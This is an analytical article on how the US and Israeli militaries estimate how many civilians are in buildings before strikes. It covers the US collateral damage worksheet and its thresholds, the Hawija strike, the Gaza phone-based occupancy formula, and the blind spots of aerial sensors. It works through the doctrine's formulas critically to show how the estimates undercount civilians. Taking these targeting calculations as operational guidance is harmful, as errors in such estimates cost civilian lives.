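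The cancelling of errors does not help with a single building. A 1-kilometre cell in a town can contain hundreds of buildings, and its population total does not show which ones are occupied. *Using gridded population and quadtree sampling units to support survey sample design* describes a household survey in Somalia whose designers rejected maps with 1-kilometre cells because the cells were too large to use in towns. Smaller cells look more precise but are generally less accurate. The European Commission's page for GHS-POP cites an "allocation accuracy" of 83% for residents at 100 metres. If this means that the map puts 17% of residents in the wrong cell, that is a respectable result for a global map, but a reviewer could not tell whether the figure for a particular cell was wrong.

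Some models estimate the number of people in each building. *LandScan mosaic enables high-resolution gridded population estimates with explicit uncertainty* (Adams, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Oak Ridge model, LandScan HD, which multiplies a building's floor area by a typical number of people per square foot for its type. The model assumes a building is residential if its type is unknown, and that it has one or two floors if the number is unknown. These guesses are reasonable for most buildings, but the assumed number of floors would be badly wrong for a tower block, and the resulting estimate would look no different from one based on complete data.

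Adams and colleagues' newer method runs the calculation many times with different plausible building types, floor counts and occupancy rates, and gives a range of results. This is an improvement because users can see from a wide range that the estimate is weak. But the occupancy rates describe ordinary use. If 1,500 people are sleeping in a school that normally has 240 pupils, the true number is probably far above the top of the range. Someone would have to watch the school or contact people who know it to find this out.

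## How the United States estimates civilian casualties before a strike

When an attack could harm people in a nearby building, US military staff use the building's size and type to estimate how many people are inside, much as Oak Ridge's building model does. This calculation is the last step of collateral damage estimation (CDE). The fullest public account of CDE is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's December 2015 instruction.

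That instruction is no longer in force. Version C, which Defense Daily describes as classified, followed in April 2018, according to a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2021). A 2024 notice cites version D, dated May 2021. Very little about either version is public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2015 procedure has survived. The basic method probably has survived, since the 2009 version from the Joint Chiefs of Staff already had the same five levels and a population density table.

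### Five questions and five levels

Staff have to answer five questions before an attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

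On the first question, CDE analysts only confirm that somebody else has identified the target, and they stop if nobody has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. They give no figures, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the military's own files, in which Hathaway and Khan found misidentification in only 4% of cases.

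An analyst cannot correct for a misidentified target later in the procedure. The estimate covers people around the target, and includes those inside only if the target is "dual-use" (has both a military and a civilian function) or if the enemy is using them as human shields. Under these rules, an analyst who received the Minab school labelled as a naval building would have had no reason to count anyone inside.

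Analysts use the five levels to answer the second, third and fourth questions with no more work than necessary. At level 1, the analyst marks out a hazard area around the target, wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level and draws a smaller area, based on a class of weapon (level 2), a particular weapon (level 3), or the sturdiness of the surrounding buildings and tighter limits on how the weapon is used (level 4). If civilian objects are still inside the area at level 4, the analyst goes to level 5 and estimates casualties. Dual-use targets, human shields and chemical hazards that staff cannot mitigate also require level 5.

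Nobody needs to count the people in a building that the weapon should not affect, so it makes sense to leave the count until last. A "low" result at any of the first four levels therefore includes no number of people. A reviewer who sees "CDE 3 Low" on a file learns that the nearest known civilian object was far enough away for the chosen weapon, but not whether anyone checked who was there.

At Level 4, analysts also assume that civilians are indoors, where walls give them some protection, because nobody can predict the movements of people outside. The Joint Chiefs accept that this limits protection to "only those objects that can be seen, sensed, or known with collection assets". Analysts must still account for predictable crowds, such as spectators at a football match.

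Level 1, which the Joint Chiefs call the most important and complex step, offers the best opportunity to find a building that is missing from the records. Analysts are supposed to search images for civilian objects that are not on the no-strike list. They may ignore a structure if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen, a dilapidated shack or a building without a roof, but not because it is small. This rule is reasonable in peacetime, but displaced families may be living in such places during a war.

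In 2009 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also required the images to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if there was no sign of change in the area. The 2015 version lets an analyst proceed without an image from the last 90 days, but the analyst has to tell the commander about the added risk. If this rule is still in force and staff followed it before the Minab strike, they either had an image that showed the school's football pitch or told a commander that they had no recent image. Even an image that meets the 90-day limit can miss displaced people, because they can fill a school in one night.

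### The calculation at level 5

At level 5, the analyst completes a worksheet with a line for each building or outdoor area that the weapon could affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out these steps:

1. Multiply the building's length, width and number of floors to get its total area in square feet.
2. Estimate what fraction of the building lies inside the hazard area, to the nearest 5%.
3. Multiply the two to get the affected area.
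4. Look up the number of people per 1,000 square feet for that type of building, by day, by night and during special events.
5. Assign a casualty factor of either 1.0 or 0.25.

The estimate for the building is then:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × density × casualty factor

The analyst sums the lines, adds any known human shields and any separate estimates for hazards such as flooding or toxic gas, and rounds up to a whole number. The total does not separate deaths from injuries.

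The casualty factor works as the share of people in the affected area whom the attack would kill or injure. It is 1.0 for outdoor areas and dual-use targets. For other buildings, it has only two possible values, 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

The density table has a row for each type of building, including schools, hospitals, shops, offices, warehouses and four kinds of housing. The public version leaves the numbers blank. Each regional command is responsible for the tables for its own area and can use several if population density varies within it. The commands send their priorities for new tables to Oak Ridge.

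According to the instruction, the densities reflect "socialized cultural norms" and are standard maximums for each activity. The figure for a school by day should therefore describe a full school, but the table has no row for a school where displaced families are living. Commands may replace the standard figure if they have better information, such as a pattern of life, and the replacement is valid only while they keep that information up to date. A command can adjust the figure to account for displaced families only if it knows they are there.

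Analysts must include any tents they observe. If they cannot establish a pattern of life for a tent, they use the population density for poor rural housing. If that density were 6 people per 1,000 square feet, they would estimate that a 200-square-foot tent held 1.2 people. If a family of six lived there, the estimate would be too low by a factor of five.

For example, a three-floor building that measures 60 by 40 feet has 7,200 square feet of floor space. If half of it is inside the hazard area, the affected area is 3,600 square feet. With an invented density of 5 people per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimate is 3.6 × 5 × 0.25 = 4.5, which the analyst rounds up to 5. The table shows how other facts about the same building would change the result.

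| What is true of the building | Calculation | Casualty estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As the analyst entered it | 3.6 × 5 × 0.25 | 5 |
| It also has an occupied basement | 4.8 × 5 × 0.25 | 6 |
| Displaced families have tripled the density | 3.6 × 15 × 0.25 | 14 |
| Part of it is in the inner half of the hazard radius | 3.6 × 5 × 1.0 | 18 |
| The last two are both true | 3.6 × 15 × 1.0 | 54 |

An analyst can check the distance in the fourth row by measuring it on a good image. The density in the third row is harder to check, because the building looks the same from above whether 36 or 108 people live in it.

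### When the estimate crosses a threshold

In 2015, commanders compared the casualty estimate with a cut-off set in the operation's rules of engagement. An estimate at or below the cut-off was labeled "5 Low". A higher estimate was labeled "5 High", and the strike then needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority.

If the cut-off in the invented example is 10, the estimate of 5 counts as low, and a commander in the region can approve the attack. The correct estimate of 14 would count as high, and the decision would go to Washington. Because the analyst missed the displaced families, the estimate understates the harm and the attack doesn't get the senior review it should have had.

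The worksheet also gives separate totals for day, night and special events. A target is "low" if any of these totals is at or below the cut-off, provided the attack takes place at that time. Suppose a school of 12,000 square feet is half inside the hazard area, with a casualty factor of 0.25. If the table gives a density of 20 by day and 0 by night, the estimates are 30 and 0, and the file will carry the restriction "Night attack only". But if 360 displaced people sleep in the school, the real density at night is 30 and the estimate should be 45. Planners following a restriction meant to protect pupils would then attack while displaced families were asleep inside. The planners who decided to hit the Mosul hospital at night reasoned in the same way.

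The military removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights until that year, regretted the change. Without such a number, she said, "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation" about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. She has a point, but staff under pressure may also come to see any estimate below a fixed number as acceptable. The public does not know exactly what now sends a case to a higher commander.

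### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are open about the method's limits. Apart from transient civilians, it does not account for:

- secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off stored ammunition or fuel
- weapons that malfunction
- unknown delivery errors, and changes that the crew make to the way they deliver the weapon

The method assumes that each weapon works as designed. Analysts leave out buildings that they judge to be shielded by other structures or by terrain. The instruction requires no estimate for weapons such as tank cannons that ground forces fire directly at a target, or for guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres that aircraft fire directly. The main danger from these weapons is where the rounds land rather than the size of the explosion. Commanders must still follow the law of war when they use them.

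There is also a shorter "field" version for targets that appear suddenly. Aircrew, forward observers or the controllers who direct air strikes usually make this estimate and pass it on by voice. The Joint Chiefs call it "a degraded mode of CDE" that can increase risk. They ask that the approval chain include a certified analyst and that staff document the estimate for later review. Level 4 is typically not authorised in the field.

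Certified analysts have more training, but their qualifying course lasts only five days, including 12 hours of practical exercises, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That is probably enough to learn the worksheet, but recognising from an image that an industrial building has become a home is a different skill. The instruction leaves that to trained imagery analysts "if time permits".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn staff never to present a level 5 estimate as a precise "casualty count". They also require the analyst to tell the commander about the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate, and to record the assumptions in the target folder. An analyst could comply by writing "5, assuming normal occupancy, residents not observed". If the analyst wrote only "CE = 5", a later reviewer could not tell whether the 5 came from a week of observation or from a table.

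### The Hawija strike

The June 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, carried out by Dutch F-16s for the US-led coalition, shows how these gaps can combine. The planners expected no civilian deaths. Khan's investigation of the Pentagon's files found that the nearest civilian object the planners had identified was a shed. The bombs set off the explosives in the factory, and the blast devastated the surrounding neighbourhood and killed as many as 70 civilians.

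The planners did not know about the displaced people living nearby, so any estimate of occupancy would have been too low. But even a perfect count might not have corrected the casualty estimate. The hazard area depends on the weapon, and the worksheet leaves out houses beyond that area, however many people live in them. Ten such houses with ten people each would add nothing to the total. If the stored explosives then destroy those houses, the error comes from the size of the hazard area, not the population density.

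The Joint Chiefs exclude secondary explosions because nobody can consistently measure or predict them, but they ask commanders to remain aware of the risk. That is a fair reason to leave them out of the formula, but a much weaker one for accepting an estimate of zero at a car-bomb factory, where the explosives are the reason for the attack. The planners could have asked who lived within a much larger radius, even if they could not say how many would die. The exclusion was still in the instruction of December 2015, six months after the strike. A secondary explosion also caused the deaths in the west Mosul building in March 2017.

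The Dutch government later set up a commission of inquiry under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister. Its report, published in January 2025, found that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American information about the target. The US instruction allows commands to share the estimation method with foreign governments taking part in an operation, but an ally in this position cannot check the estimate without the images and intelligence behind it. A Dutch officer could in principle refuse a strike, but had little basis for doing so if the file showed no expected casualties. In such a case, a second country's approval does not provide an independent check on who is there.

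### How conservative the estimate is

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the method "produces a conservative characterization of the risk of collateral damage". Its treatment of weapons supports this claim. The tables round hazard distances up, and at level 4 the distances for guided weapons are based on the least accurate guidance system for each warhead. The density figures are maximums for normal use, and the analyst rounds the final total up.

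Some of the technical evidence suggests that the method can understate the risk to civilians. The published distances assume rolling ground and soft soil, but the actual distances can be significantly larger on flat, open terrain. At level 4, the acceptable risk depends on structural damage to buildings. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, which operations have shown to be a significant hazard to civilians. They also bar the use of the method for live-fire training because it allows more risk than is acceptable in training.

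A cautious estimate of the area a weapon affects does not make up for not knowing how many people are there. Suppose that cautious rounding made the affected area in the worked example 25% too large, so that the true area was 2,880 square feet instead of 3,600. If displaced families had tripled the population density, the correct estimate would be 2.88 × 15 × 0.25 = 10.8, or 11, which is more than twice the analyst's estimate of 5. If nobody knows that a building is inhabited, the estimate will leave out its occupants, however high the other inputs are.

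The claim therefore seems justified for the reach of a weapon against known buildings in ordinary use, but it is not justified for the total number of civilians an attack will harm. The best evidence against that broader claim is the Joint Chiefs' own list of exclusions. CNA also found that most decision-makers in the cases it reviewed had expected no civilian harm, which fits poorly with a method that errs on the side of caution. However, CNA looked only at cases where harm occurred, so its sample would not include strikes that harmed fewer people than expected.

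A proper test of the method would compare estimates with results across all strikes. According to an analysis quoted by Defense Daily, the method should be recalibrated if it systematically underestimates casualties. Correcting overestimates, according to the same analysis, would give commanders more freedom to act, so the military has its own reasons to want such a test. The Pentagon says the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, Defense Daily reports.

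Such updates are reliable only if the casualty figures used in them are accurate. The Defense Department's Afghanistan study found that first assessments from the air can miss casualties, so a comparison based on them could make a poor method look good. For example, an estimate of 5 looks cautious if an aerial assessment finds no dead civilians, but it was too low if 14 people died under the rubble.

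### The reforms and what is left of them

Most of the reforms since 2022 are meant to improve the information used in these decisions and the investigations that follow strikes. The new rules came partly from Congress, which in 2019 ordered the Pentagon to write a general policy on civilian harm, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group. The August 2021 Kabul strike and a New York Times investigation into air strikes then led to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of 2022, according to ProPublica.

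The plan came closest to addressing the density problem. It called for "real-time mapping of the civilian presence" before an attack, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Someone who had mapped where displaced families were staying could have told the analyst to replace the table's figure of 5 with 15. The plan also put specialists in the regional commands and created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected data. Some of the specialists acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). That role gave them a reason to ask what a file left out.

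In December 2023, the Department of Defense issued the general policy that Congress had ordered, DoD Instruction 3000.17. The 52-page document sets out duties for preventing and responding to civilian harm, from the top of the Pentagon down to the regional commands, according to Military Times (2023). Two reviews that began in 2021 also shaped it, one of a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, and one of the battle for Raqqa.

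These reforms were still incomplete when the Trump administration cut the programme's staff in 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the action plan in a report dated 13 May 2026. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Inspector General found that the plan had progressed until 2025 and that funding then ended without any announced decision. The Inspector General also described the civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive", according to ProPublica.

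The Pentagon also stopped funding a database of civilian harm (The Intercept, 2026). This was a serious loss for casualty estimation because testing the method requires a lasting record of who died in each strike. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the center developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant might help the nine remaining employees do some of the work of 40, but it can't make up for casualty records that aren't collected.

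The legal requirements have changed much less than the staffing. In May 2025 the department sent Congress a proposal for repeal, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. A year later, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army Secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Just Security also concludes that the Pentagon is violating both federal law and its own policy. If they are right, the law and the 2023 instruction are still binding, but the military is not carrying them out.

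Senior officers had mostly wanted to keep the programme. When Hegseth polled the commands in early 2025, nine chose the smallest cut on offer, a 65% reduction in staff, and two refused to choose any cut, according to Defense One. Central Command warned that losing its team would mean "an increased risk of target misidentification and reduced battlespace awareness", but the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. The Hawija planners did not know who was living near their target, which weakens that objection.

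In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. Under his proposal, every regional command could rebuild its team, and the center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff. By late August the Pentagon had not announced a decision. In his memo, Colby reportedly justified the 70 posts by citing the need to investigate harm, report to Congress and pay compensation, all of which happen after a strike. It is unclear how many of the new staff, if any, would map where civilians are before a strike.

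## How Israel estimated who was still in buildings in Gaza

The US method starts from the number of people a type of building normally holds. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly had a better starting point, the number of people who had lived in each house before the war. But nearly 1.9 million people fled their homes in the first two months, according to NPR's *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos* (2023). The military relied heavily on mobile phone data to estimate how many people were still in a house.

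### The reported calculation

The fullest account comes from Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, an investigation for The New York Times. Seventeen soldiers and officials described a simple model that intelligence officers routinely used when they had nothing more accurate. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, had described much the same model eight months earlier. The two accounts together give these steps:

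1. Work out how many people lived in the house before the war, from its size and a list of residents.
2. Divide Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks, and use the signals that reach cell towers to estimate the number of working phones in each.
3. Compare phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the sector's residents remain.
4. Assume that every house in the sector has kept the same share of its residents.

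The calculation is then:

occupancy estimate = pre-war residents of the house × share of the sector's residents who remain

If the military thought that half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. This calculation did not always produce whole numbers.

A soldier described a similar formula to The Washington Post in December 2024. His unit had used it for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated the number of people in a district from the phones connected to a nearby cell tower, then divided that by the number thought to live there. Two people also told the Post that software analysed drone footage to count civilians, so phones may not always have been the only source.

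According to +972's sources, intelligence staff in earlier wars in Gaza spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a particular house. Some officers still made these checks after October 2023. Kingsley reports that they hacked a target's phone to hear who was around him, or tried to trace the phones of the building's other pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said officers often lacked the time or resources for this, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant.

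The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of bombing, according to Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*. At one hour per target, checking them all would have taken about 430 hours a day, or 54 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a lot of work, but a targeting centre that had about 300 soldiers, by the Post's account, could probably have managed it. Time was short partly because the military chose to attack so many targets each day.

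In earlier campaigns, the Israeli military also warned residents before some strikes, which gave people its estimate had missed a chance to leave. Before a 2014 strike on Shaldan al-Najjar, a militant commander, the military phoned his neighbours and then dropped a small projectile on the house as a warning, and everyone escaped. An order on 7 October 2023 made these "roof knocks" optional, and officers told the Times that they became rare.

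"We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," an intelligence source said in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023. The later reports contradict this. The source may have meant that each home's file contained a figure, which could be there whether or not anyone had checked the house. In the first week of the war, even that figure was often missing, according to an officer who told +972 Magazine that "you didn't really count people" because it was impossible to tell whether they were at home.

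### What "green" meant

The military's use of phone data first became public as a way to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. In October 2023 the military showed New York Times reporters a live, colour-coded map. White and red marked neighbourhoods where most residents remained, and green and yellow marked areas that were relatively clear, according to *Israel Is Tracking Those Fleeing Gaza*, Newser's summary of the Times article. Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha told the Times that the system was not "100 percent perfect" but gave the information needed to make a decision. Officers also told journalists that it helped determine what the military could do in an area and which weapons it would use, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

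Later reports give slightly different figures for green. The earliest figure is in The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023), and the most recent is in +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*.

| Report | What green meant | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, December 2023 | Up to 75% of residents had fled | A visit to the control room |
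| The Washington Post, December 2024 | A building was at 25% occupancy or less | One soldier |
| +972 Magazine, June 2025 | 0 to 20% of residents remained | Two intelligence sources |

The last two accounts are similar enough to describe versions of one system. Read literally, the first means almost the opposite, because if no more than 75% of residents had fled, at least a quarter would remain. It is probably loosely worded, but confusing the two meanings would be a serious mistake for a reviewer.

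Even a clear definition of green would not show how many people were still in a building. If an estimated 20% of pre-war residents remain, that means 2 people in a house that had 10 and 60 in a tower block that had 300, yet both buildings are green. In the soldier's unit, a green light was enough to send a building to a commander, who then decided whether to bomb it.

### The right total and the wrong houses

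Suppose a neighbourhood had 100 houses with 10 people in each before the war. The phone data correctly show that 20% of the residents remain, so 200 people are still there. The method records 10 × 0.2 = 2 people in every house.

But families tend to leave together. If they all do, 20 houses hold 10 people each and 80 are empty, so the estimate is wrong for every house even though the neighbourhood total is right. The table compares this with two other ways the same 200 people could be spread across the houses.

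| Where the 200 people are | Occupied houses | People in each occupied house | Recorded in each house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people stay in every house | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole families stay or leave | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| The remaining families gather in a few houses | 5 | 40 | 2 |

When whole families stay or leave together, the estimates are too low by 8 people in each of 20 houses and too high by 2 in each of the other 80. The underestimates and overestimates each total 160 people, so they cancel out. They would also tend to cancel out over many strikes if the military picked houses at random.

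Many of the strikes were meant to kill a particular person at home, so the military did not pick houses at random. According to +972 Magazine, tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked person entered his house, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function. If the tracking is right, the house is not one of the 80 empty ones, and if the man's family stayed with him, all ten people may be inside. The files for ten such houses would show 20 people in total, when there were 100. The formula therefore probably underestimates the number of people in the houses where the estimate matters most, even if the phone data are perfect.

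As with the US cut-off, these errors affect who can approve a strike. From 7 October 2023, mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk, Kingsley reports. A house with 40 people would be over that limit, but the file would show 2. In November the military began requiring special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. This tightened the rules, but it would not have protected 40 people in a house recorded as holding 2.

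### What phone counts miss

The estimated share of people who remain can itself be wrong. If the 200 people in the example have 100 phones and half the phones are dead, the estimate is 10% instead of 20%, and a family of ten is recorded in the file as one person.

Some causes of error are well documented in Gaza, while others are only reasonable guesses.

| Cause of error | Evidence from Gaza | Likely effect on the estimate |
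|---|---|---|
| Network blackouts | Documented | Too low |
| Dead batteries | Documented, but not how many phones were off | Too low |
| Displaced people staying with relatives | Documented in individual buildings | Too low for crowded houses |
| Phones placed in the wrong sector | A known limit of the method; frequency unknown | Too low or too high |
| Children without phones | Inferred | Depends on the formula |
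| Shared phones | Inferred | Too low if sharing increased during the war |

According to Human Rights Watch, Israel cut the power lines to Gaza, and the territory's only power station stopped working. The bombing also damaged the phone network. The Washington Post reported a near-total communications blackout on 4 December 2023, and reported that few people had electricity to charge their phones when limited service returned the next day. A gradual loss of charged phones in one sector is more dangerous than a total blackout, because it looks just like an evacuation. A total blackout should be obvious, since nobody would believe that all of Gaza had emptied in one evening.

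The soldier who spoke to the Post objected that the formula ignored children, who wouldn't have a phone. Whether this matters depends on how analysts estimated the number of people from the number of phones. Before the war, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions for more than 2 million residents, roughly one for every two people. If analysts counted each phone as one person, they would have missed about half the population. But the model described in the Times compares phone use with pre-war phone use, and most children had no phone before the war either. As with the phone data for Ukraine, this method gives a wrong estimate only if people without phones leave at a different rate from everyone else.

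Likewise, a family that always shared one phone causes no error in a comparison with pre-war levels. Sharing probably increased as phones broke or ran out of power, but this is an inference.

Even if every phone works, the formula can undercount the people in a house where relatives have moved in. Their phones may add to the sector's count, but the formula spreads the extra people over all the houses in the sector. Three officers told the Times that the model did not account for people's tendency to gather in large groups during a war.

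### The evidence and the military's replies

The military has confirmed that it used phone data to track the evacuation, and Ben Muha did so under his own name. The claim that it applied a neighbourhood's rate to individual houses rests on anonymous sources, but there are many of them and they spoke to three news organisations. Some may have spoken to more than one, but it is unlikely that they all invented the same calculation.

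The documents support parts of this account. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the military's evacuation website. For each of the 620 blocks, the data gave population figures, movements of civilians, the number of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but the data resemble what journalists had described. The population figures matched census data that were ten years old. The last Palestinian census was in 2017, so this is a little puzzling, but the figures could be a projection from an older census. If the military's pre-war counts were that old, they would leave out many of Gaza's younger children.

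The Times also reviewed dozens of military records, including internal assessments which show that Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues in November and December 2023 to use more drone surveillance to check for civilians, and that little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. Two senior US military officials said that, from November onwards, American special operations officers had repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. These warnings came from people within the two militaries, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

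The Israeli military has defended its methods in general terms:

- In April 2024 it told +972 Magazine that "each target is examined individually", with its own assessment of military advantage and expected collateral damage.
- In December 2024 it sent the Times a 700-word statement, which acknowledged that the rules of engagement had changed but did not address questions about the model.
- That month it also told The Washington Post that its data-processing tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

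+972 asked for comment on its June 2025 article but had printed no reply. The April 2024 statement may be true without answering the criticism. An officer could examine each house individually, with its own file and figure, and the figure could still come from the rate for the whole neighbourhood. To rebut the reports, the military would have to show that someone usually checked who was in the house.

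Most of what has appeared in 2026 concerns *NAZA*, a documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor, in *נז״א*, the film's website, state that 24 soldiers from intelligence and strike roles appear in it, and list the deliberate killing of civilians in supposedly "empty" neighbourhoods among its findings. The film builds on Local Call's investigations, and Abraham also wrote the April 2024 article, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. That doubt is fair to raise about anonymous testimony. But a sincere attempt to limit casualties could still use a formula that gives the wrong number of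 people for each house.

### Comparing estimates with deaths

In June 2025 +972 Magazine reported that three times as many civilians died at one recently bombed school as the army had thought were there. Unless everyone in the school died, the number present was even higher. This is the most direct comparison but also the hardest to check, because the article does not identify the school or give either number. It is also unclear how the military made the estimate. The formula for houses could not have produced it, because a school has no pre-war residents. The case is therefore evidence that Israeli estimates could be far too low, but not that this formula was the cause.

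The best-documented case is the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City, which Israel hit on 16 November 2023. Israel said it was trying to destroy a tunnel. Kingsley reports that 16 people lived in the house before the war, but dozens of relatives had since moved in, and 52 people were inside when Israel struck. Two surviving brothers, who drew a family tree with the names, counted at least 42 dead.

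The military has not published its estimate for the house. The surrounding neighbourhood was largely empty by then, and if 20% of residents remained, the formula would give 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 people. Even if nobody had left the neighbourhood, it would give only 16, less than a third of the true number. A more careful search might also have failed, because phone reception had gone down across Gaza several hours earlier, and an officer who tried to trace the residents' phones might have concluded that the house was empty.

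In May 2025 a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of Alaa al-Najjar, a doctor, and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband later died of his wounds. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that residents had evacuated Khan Younis. One of +972's sources said the evacuation tables showed the area he worked on in Khan Younis as green when it clearly was not empty. If all 12 members of the family were on the pre-war list, the formula would give at most 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 people for a green area. The actual estimate is not public.

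In at least one case, however, the army's estimate was not obviously too low. A source told +972 Magazine that the army had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in an October 2023 strike on Ayman Nofal, a senior Hamas commander. *The Killings They Tweeted*, an investigation by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, puts the toll at 92 or more. The figures are not strictly comparable, since 300 may have been an upper limit and not a prediction, and Airwars may have missed bodies under the rubble.

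For most strikes, outsiders have only the death toll. Airwars found that at least 114 civilians, many of them newly displaced, died when Israel bombed the area around the al-Taj tower in Gaza City in October 2023. The toll shows how crowded a building could be, but without the military's estimate of how many people were there, outsiders cannot tell whether that estimate was wrong, or by how much.

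An average error cannot be calculated from these cases because they are not a representative sample. Journalists and their sources have good reason to report a house where dozens of people died unexpectedly, but an empty house that the file wrongly listed as holding two people does not make the news. The invented neighbourhood has 80 such empty houses. The overall death toll does not help either. Israeli military officials reportedly accepted in January 2026 that about 70,000 people had died in Gaza, but the military has not released the estimates needed for a comparison.

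The Malaka case shows that the formula can fail badly when relatives move in, and the worked example shows that it would fail in the same way wherever families gather. Finding out how often it failed would require comparing estimates with results across many strikes, the same test that the US method needs. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count dead civilians even when it reviewed a strike, so the military may not know the average error either.

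## What aerial sensors and person detectors fail to see

The Israeli Air Force analysts who worried about civilians in Gaza wanted more drone surveillance. Drone video can correct an estimate based on phone signals or an old census, but only for people the camera can record, and software that searches the video will miss some of them.

### Area, detail and angle

A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so an image that covers more ground shows less detail. The width of ground in an image is the number of pixels across it multiplied by the width of ground each pixel covers. The table shows this for a 4K video camera, which has 3,840 pixels across, and uses an assumed adult size of about 45 by 25 centimetres, seen from directly above.

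| Ground covered by one pixel | Width of ground in the image | Size of an adult in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 77 m | 22 × 12 pixels |
| 5 cm | 192 m | 9 × 5 pixels |
| 15 cm | 576 m | 3 × 2 pixels |

Zooming in until the camera's view is half as wide also makes it half as tall. The view then covers a quarter of its former area, and people in the other three quarters no longer appear in the video.

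More cameras help. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Gorgon Stare, a US system of 368 cameras that records 1.8 billion pixels per frame from a drone at 7,000 metres. According to the paper, it can watch a city of 10 by 10 kilometres at 15 centimetres per pixel. But 1.8 billion pixels of that size would cover only about 40 of those 100 square kilometres, so the detail is probably coarser over much of the image. Even at 15 centimetres per pixel, an adult seen from above fills about six pixels, which may be enough to follow someone walking but is very little for recognising someone lying down.

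Viewing angle also affects detection. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compares 22 detectors on drone images taken straight down and at a slant, 30 degrees below the horizontal. From 100 metres, the best detector scored 51 out of 100 on the straight-down images and 39 on the slanted ones, in which objects hide one another and look distorted. The score combines precision and recall for 12 kinds of object, including cars and boats, so it does not measure the share of people detected.

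A slanted view also leaves a blind strip behind every building. When a camera looks down at 30 degrees below the horizontal, a building 10 metres tall hides the ground for 10 ÷ tan 30°, or about 17 metres, behind it, which is enough to cover a street. *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment* (Hague and Wolek, 2025) presents a way to plan a drone's route to allow for these strips, by calculating the positions from which it would probably have a clear view. A camera pointed straight down avoids the strips but records roofs and no doorways.

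### Roofs, trees, darkness and gaps in time

A thermal camera cannot see through a wall or a roof. It records the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, and brick, concrete, roof tiles and even ordinary window glass block the radiation from people behind them. The image therefore shows the temperature of the building's outer surfaces. It can reveal a warm chimney, a recently used engine or heat leaking from a room, which suggest that somebody is using the building, but it doesn't show how many people are inside.

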